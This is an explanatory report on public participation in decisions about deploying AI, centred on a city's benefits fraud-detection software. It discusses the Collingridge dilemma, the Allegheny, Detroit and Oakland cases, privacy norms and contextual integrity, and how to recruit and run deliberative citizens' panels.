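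A question can also be too broad for an assessor to use. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. They argue that rival companies and countries will slow down only if each can trust the others to do the same, and that evaluators engaged by the companies can't provide enough of that trust. The assembly's answer might influence international policy, but it wouldn't help a benefits office decide whether to buy fraud-detection software.

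It is usually best to ask the widest question that the deployer can still act on. Organisers can check this by writing down beforehand which answers would change what the deployer does, and who would make the change. If a city has signed a contract it can't leave, the organisers should say so in the invitation. They should still record any calls to drop the system, because the city can return to them when the contract ends.

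### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem with the timing of such decisions. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but don't know enough about the harm it will do. Once the harm is visible, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

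The benefits office faces both sides of the dilemma. Before the purchase, claimants can only guess what the software will do to them. Two years later they can describe its effects precisely, but by then the office may have let its experienced investigators go and based its targets on the software's scores. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* warns that AI spreads so quickly that norms form by default before the public can debate them. Waiting may not even settle the facts. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than Collingridge's version, and points to other scholars who emphasize uncertainty more than the order of events.

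Collingridge had less faith in forecasts than in decisions that are easy to reverse. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost", and where nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs. Suppose one vendor wants €2 million up front for five years, while another charges €450,000 a year and lets the city leave after any year. The yearly contract costs €250,000 more over five years, but if the city stops after one year, it will have spent €450,000 instead of €2 million. Counting fees alone, the yearly contract is cheaper on average if the chance of stopping after the first year is above about 14%. It also makes consultation more useful, because the city can still end the arrangement in response to claimants' experience of the first year.

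Genus and Stirling point out that money is only one obstacle to changing course. Competition can focus attention on improving one technology instead of exploring alternatives, and experts tend to be too optimistic about the projects that employ them.

### When input can still alter a decision

The dilemma is a reason to ask people more than once, since they know different things at different stages.

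| Point | What the city can still change | What to ask claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Whether software is the remedy | Why do wrong payments happen, and what would prevent them? |
| Procurement | Permitted uses, audit rights, the right to leave the contract | What must the vendor prove, and what should end the contract? |
| Design | Data, settings, the explanation claimants receive | Which of the records about you are often wrong? |
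| Pilot | Whether to expand, and with what changes | What happened after the software flagged your claim? |
| Renewal | Whether to keep, change, replace or drop the system | Is this better than what it replaced? |

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on how cities should govern AI in public space, compares eight participatory AI projects and concludes that people tend to experience participation as token when it starts after the organisers have chosen the objectives and data. The thesis particularly emphasises procurement, because the contract can give a city the right to inspect the system, limit its uses and pause or end it. A city that signs without those terms may be unable to act on criticism it later accepts.

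Renewal is easy to overlook because nothing new seems to be happening. Collingridge wanted public debate to continue for as long as a technology was in use, even if that occasionally meant reversing a deep commitment. A pilot is a real decision point only if the city says beforehand what result would end it. A council may complete its fundamental rights impact assessment after buying the system, by which time the first two decision points have passed.

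### A county that began with procurement

The child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County, whose accuracy the Stanford researchers evaluated, shows how early the question of whether to use a data tool at all can be settled. According to the county Department of Human Services' own account, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the process began with a request for proposals in 2014, and the tool went into use in August 2016. The county was exploring how to use its existing data more effectively. Requesting proposals on that basis means assuming that a data tool is the answer.

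Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) includes the question of whether the local community was involved in the decision to use the county's predictive risk modeling tool. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, a study of public-sector participation, Pandey and Saxena (2026) quote a passage from this document reporting six project-specific meetings, including three early ones to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation for the county, lists the stakeholders as the department's own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document in which the families whose records are used to produce the score appear as participants, before or after the purchase.

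At the meetings, presenters addressed whether the tool would collect new data about families, explaining that it used only data the county already owned. Affected families in a 2019 study objected to the way such tools treat poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county considered or rejected this objection. The county's outside ethics reviewers wrote that it was hard to conceive of an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument, but they did not ask whether signs of poverty should count towards the score.

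The county appears to have consulted differently on a later programme, Hello Baby. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) describes discussions with groups of families, from 2017 onwards, about how comfortable they were with the use of data to identify and contact them. The county says it incorporated all the input into development, but this is hard to check without a list of what people asked for and what changed.

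### What the October 2026 study did and found

The Allegheny papers are eight of the study's 22 documents. Seven more concern facial recognition in Detroit, and the other seven concern Oakland's law on surveillance technology. They include contracts, evaluations, police policies, ordinances, press coverage and papers by community groups. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a method of reading texts closely for the power relations behind their wording. They coded each document for five things:

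- whether the public's voice appears as a quotation, a paraphrase, a statistic or not at all;
- which words describe the public's contribution, such as "feedback" or "opposition";
- which words justify the decision, such as "data-driven";
- where in the document the public's views appear;
- what community sources said that the official document leaves out.

Pandey developed the coding scheme on the first ten documents and applied it to the other twelve. Saxena coded all 22 independently, and the two resolved their coding disagreements by discussion.

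Detroit's police department signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or city council approval. Civil rights groups campaigned against it for years. At a hearing in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract anyway. In 2021 it passed an ordinance that requires a hearing and a vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology but makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

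Oakland came closest to giving the public real control. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a nonbinding recommendation from a citizen Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's relative success to four conditions: the council's power to refuse was in the law before any particular consultation began, the reviewing body was independent of the police, the city bore the burden of proof, and review continued every year. Even so, a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents from the commission, whose nine volunteers had no full-time staff.

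Pandey and Saxena attribute these outcomes to a "legibility trap". Authorities record participation in categories they choose beforehand, such as attendance or themes of feedback, and a demand not to use the system fits none of them. Better record-keeping therefore doesn't help if the categories stay the same. They say that a single well-designed exercise that held a working public system to account without any outside legal authority would refute their argument, but they found none in the literature they reviewed.

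The evidence is stronger for what the documents omit than for why participation failed. The researchers chose three American cases for contrast and report no statistics on how often the two coders agreed. Their method calls for a community-written document in each case, but they list none for Allegheny. The 2019 study that recorded the families' objection is not among the 22 documents either, and one of its authors had also worked on the report about the tool's development. The account of the Detroit hearing comes from a local radio station, WDET, so it can't show everything the councillors considered. A simpler explanation for Detroit is that the council heard the demand to end the contract and voted against it. Councilmember James Tate argued that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and those victims are also an affected group.

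The study's advice is useful even if its explanation is only partly right. Policymakers should publish demands not to deploy a system alongside other dissent, require the agency to prove its case for using the system, pay for independent community review, and make continued use depend on a yearly check.

### How much power to offer

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen involvement in urban programmes, published the best-known scale of participation in 1969. Her ladder has eight rungs. The lowest two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to win people over or treat their objections as a problem to cure. Arnstein regarded the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because people may receive information and give their views but officials still decide. Placation might mean giving claimants two of the fifteen seats on an advisory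 board. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, in which residents negotiate decisions, hold most of the authority, or run the programme themselves.

Mushkani stresses that the ladder measures how power is distributed, not how many people attend. By that standard, most AI projects rank low. Pandey and Saxena cite a survey of more than 80 papers in which most projects only consulted people. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, found that the labs' approach was piecemeal and gave participants no decision-making power.

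The five-level spectrum from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) is easier to use when planning an exercise, because each level comes with a promise to the public.

| Level | Promise, in brief | For the fraud software |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | We will keep you informed | The city publishes how the software works and how to complain |
| Consult | We will listen and tell you how your views influenced the decision | Claimants comment on a draft policy and the city replies |
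| Involve | Your concerns will shape the options | Claimants help develop the options over several meetings |
| Collaborate | We will follow your advice as far as possible | Claimants and officials write the conditions of use together |
| Empower | We will carry out what you decide | A claimants' panel can stop the purchase |

Arnstein's ladder implies that higher rungs are better, whereas the spectrum lets organisers choose a level to suit the decision. New wording for a letter may need only consultation, but a rule that lets software stop payments calls for more public involvement. This flexibility also makes it easy for a deployer to choose "consult" every time. Publishing the chosen level and the reason for it each time makes that habit visible. Some public bodies can't legally hand over a decision, but they can promise to vote on the panel's recommendations in public and explain any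 they reject.

### Listing the people affected

Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology affects. Democratic theory offers two tests. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, while the all-subjected principle gives it only to people whom the decision binds. In the case of the fraud software, a claimant's children pass only the first test. Because the purpose of an assessment is to find harm, it should start with the wider test. Everyone on the resulting list has a claim to be heard, but not necessarily to an equal vote.

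The city could draw up its list as follows.

1. Trace a claim from start to finish. Note whose past records trained the software, whose claims it scores, who acts on the scores and who can lose money.
2. Add people who feel the result without dealing with the office, such as partners and children, landlords waiting for rent, and food banks.
3. Look for people whom the software affects without scoring them. Some may stop claiming because they fear a false accusation, and others may wait longer while staff deal with flagged claims.
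4. Divide groups whose members would have different experiences. Claimants with irregular earnings or a shared address may look suspicious to the software, and those with limited English may struggle to clear themselves.
5. Compare the list with complaints, appeals and the case files of advice charities. Ask everyone consulted who is missing, and continue until new conversations stop adding groups.
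6. Rank the groups by the seriousness of the possible harm, their exposure to it, and how hard it is for them to be heard in other ways. A small group that could lose its income may come before a large one that faces a short delay.
7. Publish the list, including any groups left out and the reasons. Record whether each group's own members took part or professionals spoke for them, and review the list at renewal.

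The last record would have revealed the gap in Allegheny County, where service providers and advocates attended but no document shows that families took part. The ranking matters most for general-purpose AI, because without it the all-affected principle could cover most of the world's population. Recruiting people by lottery to get the general public's view as well is a separate task.

### The case against holding an exercise

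In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) makes five objections to broader and deeper public participation in AI governance: it meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

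The objection about duplication is strong where an elected body has made the decision. Detroit's council did so in 2020, and it isn't obvious that the campaigners had a better claim to speak for the city. But no elected official had approved the original contract in 2017. Elected bodies also often leave difficult value choices open, as EU lawmakers did when they required "appropriate" accuracy. Supporters generally want participation to add to elected government. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a series of essays by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, describes how members of the Paris Citizens' Assembly worked with politicians and officials to turn 43 ideas on homelessness into a bill of 20 measures. The elected city council voted the bill into law in July 2024.

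Cost is a more serious objection. Money spent on meetings can't be spent on caseworkers, and unpaid evening sessions favour people with free time and no caring duties, so an exercise may give more influence to those who already have it. Mushkani proposes budgeting for participants' pay, translation and facilitation from the start. That makes participation fairer but more expensive, so a small town may have to reserve it for decisions that can do serious harm, or share an exercise with other towns buying the same product.

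Critics also doubt that ordinary people are competent to judge AI. Gilman's reply applies to the fraud software. Once an expert has told lay participants how many honest claimants would have their payments stopped, they can judge whether catching more fraud justifies that. The reply does not resolve Himmelreich's worry about moral blind spots, which is another reason for individual rights to limit what any panel may approve.

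Pandey and Saxena, on the other side of the debate, partly support Himmelreich's claim that participation is the wrong remedy. They also doubt that better consultation can correct an unjust system, but they conclude that communities need legal power outside the agency, while he looks to better administration. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken, while accepting that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Pandey co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent of each other.

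Some participation exercises aren't worth holding. If the law already forbids a use, a panel's approval can't make it lawful, and if the deployer won't change anything, a notice saying so takes less of people's time than a meeting. A benefits office with hundreds of complaints about a form that fails on smartphones should fix the form without consulting people first.

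## Finding out which norms a society holds and wants to keep

A city that knows whom its fraud software affects still has to find out what treatment those people and the wider public consider acceptable. It can find part of the answer in laws, professional codes, surveys and everyday practice before it holds any meetings. These sources often disagree, so an official who relies on only one can usually pick one that supports a decision already made.

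### Six places to look

| Source | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutions and rights law | Commitments that bind even the government | The wording is general, and the law can lag behind moral opinion |
| Professional codes | What practitioners expect of one another, often in detail | The profession wrote the code and may have protected itself |
| Long-standing public values | Aims that nearly everyone endorses | Agreement can vanish when two aims conflict |
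| Opinion surveys | How many people hold a view | Answers depend on the wording and on what respondents know |
| Observed practice | What people do when a choice has real costs | People may go along with something because they have no alternative |
| Judgements after discussion | What people think once they have heard evidence and objections | Few people take part, and the organisers choose the evidence |

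*Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy* (2022) argues for using law as a guide to a society's norms, because policymaking in a democracy is a continuous effort to combine people's values into something that many groups can accept. Law also has the practical advantage that deployers must obey it. But *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out that laws do not always match the norms people live by. A statute also reflects who had the votes when it passed. Colorado's legislature reversed itself on AI impact assessments within two years, and residents' values probably didn't change that fast.

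Professional codes are most useful where a profession has long dealt with a similar problem. Doctors' duty of confidentiality gives the assessor of a medical chatbot much more detail than a general right to privacy. However, American lawyers' codes long banned advertising in the name of professional dignity, and the ban also made it hard for clients to compare fees. In 1977 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not stop lawyers from advertising prices for routine services.

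Surveys and observed practice can suggest conflicting norms. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% discussed their finances. The same respondents doubted that their conversations would stay private, and on average they refused to give chatbots access to their email or search history, even in exchange for a premium subscription worth $200. They seem to use the service despite their objections, so their behaviour alone could be mistaken for acceptance. Because the survey covered only ChatGPT users, it left out anyone who avoids the service to protect their privacy.

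Discussion can help when people have not yet formed a stable view. However, *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on deliberation and selection by lottery, and should pay more attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. An assessor who uses a panel also learns only what a few informed people think, while the city will have to answer to residents who never heard the evidence.

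### Public values

Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public administration, developed the idea of public values as an alternative to judging policy by economic efficiency. He defines them as a society's broad agreement on what citizens are entitled to, what they owe one another and the state, and which principles government should follow. In *Public values and public failure in US science policy*, Bozeman and Sarewitz (2005) use "public failure" for cases where neither the market nor the government provides what those values require. Their example is AIDS drugs, which succeeded commercially while most people with HIV worldwide could not get them. By the same reasoning, fraud-detection software could save a city money and still be a public failure if it left honest claimants without an income.

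In spring 2026 the policy scholar John P. Nelson argued in *What Do We Want From AI?* that AI policy should start from public values. He writes that experts have largely converged on principles such as fairness and transparency, but people disagree fiercely about what fairness means in practice. Public values, he argues, have the advantage of having already been through long political argument. He cites Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 Americans, in which over 90% supported values including freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80% supported others including privacy and the protection of minority interests. Nelson lists nine values for judging new technologies: civil liberties, equal rights, democratic governance, the rule of law, national security, public safety, shared prosperity, public health and environmental health. He then matches policies to values, for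 example linking due process and equal rights to a rule that people must know when software decides on their loan and be able to appeal to a human.

But Nelson's objection to AI principles also applies to public values, because people can agree on them while disagreeing about cases. The abstract of Bozeman (2019), in *Public values*, reports widespread agreement on a handful of values but inconsistent responses when people applied them to described situations. In a national survey that The Fulcrum describes, 81% of Americans wanted free speech protected "at all costs", yet most also said that some speech is harmful enough to need limits. Nelson accepts that people disagree about what the values mean in particular cases. He expects public deliberation and political experiments, especially in the American states, to settle more of these disagreements than opinion polls can.

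Researchers also disagree about how to identify public values. Bozeman and Fukumoto (2019), in *Public Values Theory*, call this the "identification problem" and note that empirical studies tend to examine the preferences of public employees. Founding documents are not a neutral source either. Bozeman and Sarewitz include a "right to subsistence" among the values in America's founding documents, although the US Constitution contains no such right and Americans have argued about welfare for generations.

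Public values are therefore better for deciding what an assessment must cover than for deciding whether a system passes. A claimants' group can cite them as good grounds for rejecting an assessment that measures only the money saved, but the city cannot use them to determine how many honest claimants it is acceptable to flag wrongly.

### Contextual integrity as a working test

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a more precise test for norms about information. Her 2004 theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy or personal control. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about a symptom expects the doctor to share it with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

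*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists the five things an assessor must name to describe an information flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information moves. Consent is the most familiar condition, but there are many others, such as notice or legal authorisation.

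Suppose a school's software supplier starts selling pupils' records to a lender, which uses them to score loan applications from young adults.

| | Accepted flow | New flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The school | The school's software supplier |
| Recipient | A university | A lender |
| Subject | A former pupil | A former pupil |
| Type of information | Grades | Grades, absences and disciplinary notes |
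| Condition | The pupil applies and asks the school to send them | The supplier sells the records without telling the pupil |

Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary* describes three possible results of the comparison. The new flow may conform to the accepted norm, depart from it, or not be covered by any norm. This flow departs from the norm in every row except the subject, so there is a presumption against it. The assessor then tests that presumption by asking whether the flow helps or harms the purposes and values of the setting. A school needs pupils to attempt difficult subjects and to tell teachers about trouble at home. Pupils have less reason to do either if a bad term can raise the price of a loan years later. The records might help a lender approve people who have no credit history. But the lender could learn something similar from rent payments that applicants choose to share,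 so the case for selling school records is weak.

Changing one row can change the answer. A student who applies for a loan to pay for a degree may reasonably expect the college to confirm some details to the lender. US federal law reflects this distinction. It generally requires written consent to disclose education records but makes an exception for financial aid the student has applied for. Consent would mean less if every lender demanded school records and refused loans to anyone who withheld them.

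The assessor also has to track what happens to the information after it is collected. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that anyone assessing privacy harm must ask whether the information was later transferred, inferred from other data, or used in a different setting. The lender might never receive a school record but could buy phone location data and work out who was at home during lessons. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, notes that bare GPS coordinates fall outside the theory's norms because they appear to have no meaning. The assessor can address this by recording the type of information as "absences from school", since that is what the lender learns.

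The test still depends on finding the accepted norm. Several tests of whether language models respect privacy take that norm from legal sources. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes GoldCoin, which builds its cases from the US health privacy law HIPAA, and PrivaCI-Bench, which uses real court decisions. Such sources are easy to defend, but they cover only situations that lawmakers or litigants have dealt with.

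Surveys can fill some of the gaps, though their results do not always fit the theory of contextual integrity. Tran and colleagues showed each respondent 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations, with seven details that varied. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying information changed the ratings. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or what the purpose was, although the theory suggests both should matter. The researchers suggest that respondents may object to sharing no matter who receives the data, or that the scenarios left out the distinctions people care about. Norms for chatbot conversations may also be too new to differ by recipient.

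### Asking about a fact or about a rule

The wording of a question can change the norm an assessor finds, even when the rule is simple. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, rules for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each code banned three features, any one of which was a violation. The dress code, for example, banned high skin exposure, text or images on clothing, and short shorts or skirts.

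The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each code they used 2,000 images or comments. For each item, twenty people answered factual questions about whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then applied the code and counted a violation whenever someone had reported a banned feature. Another twenty people read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer. If judging a violation only required checking the facts, both methods would give the same results.

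The two methods gave different results, with people who judged the rule directly finding fewer violations. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The results differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

The researchers checked several other explanations. The gap remained when they told people answering the factual questions what the judgement was for, such as deciding whether an outfit suited an office or school. It also didn't matter whether the question was about breaking the code or complying with it, or whether people gave their verdict before or after identifying the features. The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone, but they did not test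 this.

Models trained on the factual answers learned the harsher standard. They predicted people's direct judgements less accurately and wrongly flagged more violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it does when 20% to 40% of the training labels are corrupted or at least half of the data is thrown away.

The exact percentages may not apply to real systems. The researchers chose items in which at least one banned feature could arguably be present, so borderline cases were probably more common than in everyday use. The codes were fictional, and nobody lost a job or a benefit because of an answer. Real consequences might make people more cautious about finding a violation, or less cautious if they distrust the person they are judging.

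The experiment matters for test data because a system can look accurate when its training and test labels share an error. Suppose an auditor asks people whether past benefit claims left out a change of address, and counts every "yes" as a broken rule. People who had read the rule might decide that two weeks on a friend's sofa was not a change of address. Software trained on the factual answers would do well on the auditor's test while flagging more claimants than people who had read the rule would.

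The auditor should therefore show labellers the rule, use cases from the benefits office, and ask the question that the software's output will answer. Balagopalan and colleagues call such a test set the simplest step a model's user can take. They also want developers to disclose the wording they gave labellers, and stress the need for several labels per item. Several labels keep a record of disagreement for whoever later combines the answers.

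Direct judgements can still be unfair, for instance if labellers give the benefit of the doubt mainly to people like themselves. The researchers recommend collecting judgements in conditions designed to limit bias, although this costs more than buying ready-made labels. The auditor could remove names and nationalities from the claims and recruit some labellers who have claimed benefits.

### Unjust norms

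A widespread norm can be wrong. In 1970, American lenders commonly asked married women for their husbands' signatures. Under the *Interactive Glossary*'s procedure for applying contextual integrity, an information flow that conforms to existing norms needs no further evaluation, so this practice would have been accepted. Congress banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status in 1974.

An assessor should examine accepted norms as well as departures from them. One way is to identify the people a norm disadvantages and ask them, separately from those who benefit, whether they accept the reasons for it. Broad public support is weak evidence here, since most people may never have had to live with the norm's effects.

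### Norms that AI is changing

Using AI can change the norms that assessors judge it by. If the benefits office starts letting software stop payments, three years later claimants may no longer expect a caseworker to call first. A survey then could find little objection, and the city might take this as approval of a practice that the city itself introduced.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the labelling study, argues in AI2050's *Community Perspective* that human values are an equilibrium people reach through constant interaction, not a fixed truth to build into a machine. She concludes that AI systems must be able to adapt as that equilibrium shifts. This is a good reason to update criteria, but a system that adapts to norms it has helped to weaken could weaken them further.

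The city can guard against this by recording people's expectations before the launch and asking the same questions at renewal. If the answers have changed, it should find out why. Claimants may have learned that the software makes fewer mistakes than they feared, which is a reason to relax a criterion. They may instead have given up complaining because nobody replied, in which case the original norm should stand.

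### Norms that differ between communities

Norway lets residents look up one another's taxable income, while US federal law makes individual tax returns confidential. The same income-checking software could therefore respect the norms of one country and violate those of the other. *Values & Norms To Align AI*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI, proposes setting norms at three levels. The whole world would agree on a few minimum norms, countries or blocs such as the EU would set more substantial ones, and individuals, groups and companies would decide the rest.

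This division is useful for a provider that sells one product in many countries, but it doesn't resolve disagreements within a country. Leaving the rest to companies is also risky when the people a system affects are not their customers. Job applicants, for example, don't choose an employer's hiring filter and can't easily switch to another.

Communities also differ in how they settle disputes about norms. Hadfield describes fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, who take disagreements to their elders. Her team asked people whether they would help enforce an elders' ruling. People felt less obliged to help if the elders had not made the customary announcement of the meeting in all the villages. An outside assessor who gathers opinions in a way the community does not recognise may get an answer that its members feel free to ignore.

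### What a majority may not keep

Public support for protecting minorities may weaken when their interests conflict with the majority's. When Gallup and the Kettering Foundation asked Americans whether laws should follow what is best for the majority even if this harms minority groups, 37% agreed, 32% disagreed and 31% were neutral. In Bozeman's earlier survey, more than 80% supported protecting minority interests. The surveys differ in date and wording, but the contrast suggests that a survey about a particular AI system could find most respondents in favor of treating some people badly.

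Rights limit what such a majority can decide. Mulligan and Bamberger describe rights-based regulation as setting a minimum level of protection for everyone, whereas risk-based regulation lets society accept more risk in return for greater benefits. The contrast is less sharp in practice because European law lets governments restrict most rights, including privacy, if the restriction has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions.

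The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from different agencies and identify people who might be committing benefit fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was an important aim but ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court found that the law did not fairly balance the two and that the system was too opaque for anyone to check. A poll showing strong support for tackling fraud would have backed only the aim, which the court had already accepted.

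Rights depend partly on public opinion. Hadfield points out that what a constitution permits depends on what the community, and ultimately its highest court, currently thinks. But changing a constitutional right usually takes years of public argument, so a single survey or panel cannot remove the right.

An assessor should rule out unlawful options before asking the public to choose among the rest. Rights law sets a minimum, and the public may want more. For example, a court might allow software to suspend a payment if the claimant can appeal quickly, but residents might insist that a caseworker speak to the claimant first.

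## Running a deliberative panel

In a deliberative panel, a small group of ordinary people hears evidence, questions the people who gave it, debates the issue and gives a reasoned judgement. This gives members information that survey respondents may lack. For example, people who tell a survey that a caseworker should always ring a claimant before the office stops a payment may not know how long those calls take, or how much money goes out in the meantime. Organisers choose the members by sortition, a lottery usually balanced to match the population. Citizens' juries, panels and assemblies are versions of the same method, and according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* the name depends on size and country. An OECD database that the guide cites had recorded 733 of them by October 2023. Few have dealt with AI.

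Suppose the city decides to put its fraud-detection software to a panel of 40 residents before it signs the contract.

### The mandate

Once the city has settled the question and who will act on the answer, it should also say when the decision will be made and how it will respond to the panel. Two British juries in 2019 had a clear mandate. The government had already told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, to write guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on explaining AI decisions, and the jurors' conclusions could inform that guidance. ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) describes how the regulator and a patient-safety research centre in Manchester commissioned the juries to consider how much accuracy to give up in an AI system so that its decisions can be explained.

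The Belgian citizens' panel on AI had a looser mandate. Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU Council in early 2024, and its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, hoped the panel's messages would inspire the next European Commission's agenda and help the Belgian government form its positions. No particular decision depended on the panel's recommendations. EU negotiators had already agreed the text of the AI Act, so the panel's call to classify deepfakes as high-risk under the Act came too late to change their classification.

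A company can convene a panel too. Meta has run a series of "community forums" on AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the forums are meant to gather public feedback that complements what the company hears from experts and others. This leaves Meta free to choose which results to use.

The convener's reputation also matters. Before a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, the organisers asked 734 residents whom they trusted to develop and use AI responsibly. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports that 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes, 42% in the Swiss authorities, and barely 2% in social media companies. A benefits office that many claimants distrust might do better to ask a university or the city's ombudsman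 to host the panel.

### Size and length

Small panels give everyone time to speak. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), which reports on the British juries, explains that 18 was a convenient number because it divides into six groups of three or three groups of six. The Belgian panel had 60 members, who did much of their work in subgroups and rotated between them. Meta's forum in October 2023 had 1,545 participants in four countries, according to *Navigating the Future of AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. Forums this large allow researchers to measure changes of opinion, but they are too big for a single discussion, so participants mostly talk in small groups.

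The British juries sat for five consecutive days. The Swiss assembly met over two weekends, and the Belgian panel met over three weekends in eight weeks. Consecutive days keep the evidence fresh in members' minds but are difficult for people with jobs. A gap between weekends gives members time to think and organisers time to find experts on whatever has come up.

The broader the question, the longer the panel should run. The British juries spent five days on one trade-off in four settings. The Belgian panel had six days to cover all of AI, from copyright to defence, and produced nine key messages, an average of less than a day for each. A city discussing one product could probably manage in four days.

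### Drawing lots

Good recruitment usually involves two draws. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office picked 7,000 addresses at random, and the organisers sent each one a questionnaire and an invitation. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and able to come for all four days. The organisers then ran a weighted draw, which gave volunteers a higher chance of selection the more they would help the group match targets for age, sex, education and political position.

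The second draw is needed because volunteers differ from other people. In the Swiss case, 44% of those who answered the questionnaire had a university-level education, compared with 49% of the volunteers. The weighted draw lowered the share to 37.5% in the assembly. People well to the right politically made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the assembly, so the draw corrected that gap only slightly. It also can't correct for the roughly nine in ten recipients who ignored the letter.

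Advertising for members is quicker. The organisers of the British juries found most members through a job website, and chose 36 of 451 applicants to match the census. They also matched them on opinion, using a national survey question about how comfortable people were with automated decisions, and 64% were uncomfortable in both the survey and the juries. The Jefferson Center, which helped to run the juries, lists the recruitment method as "random selection", but even with the census match, someone who wasn't looking at job adverts that month had almost no chance of being picked.

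### The arithmetic of representation

Suppose that 2% of the city's residents would need an interpreter to answer a fraud accusation. Each seat in a random draw has a 98% chance of going to somebody else, so a panel of 40 has about a 45% chance (0.98^40) of including none of these residents.

| Members drawn at random | Average number from a 2% group | Chance of none at all |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.2 | 80% |
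| 18 | 0.4 | 70% |
| 40 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 60 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 150 | 3.0 | 5% |

The panel of 40 has a further 36% chance of having exactly one such member, who would have to speak for everyone in the group. The chance of two or more is 19%. These figures assume that everyone is equally willing to come. If people who need an interpreter are half as likely to volunteer, they make up about 1% of the pool, and the chance of having none on the panel rises to 67%.

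Balancing a panel for age, sex and education does nothing to include a small language group unless the organisers also balance for language. Making the panel bigger adds few members of the group and costs a lot. Organisers usually over-sample the group instead, which means giving it more places than its share of the population.

The Belgian organisers made extra efforts to recruit two groups. They wanted a third of members to be aged 16 to 24, partly because people under 16 have no vote at all, and they sent half of their 16,200 letters to less well-off people, who volunteer less often. Young people took 23 of the 60 seats, but the second effort was less successful. People with higher education held 47% of the seats against a target of 41%, and only two members had left school after the primary stage. Sending extra letters to a group is therefore not enough, and organisers may have to reserve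 seats for it.

Reserving seats is feasible because the pool of volunteers is much larger than the panel. The Belgian letters brought in 1,170 volunteers, and a group that makes up 2% of such a pool has about 23 members. To identify them, the organisers only need to ask the relevant question on the registration form.

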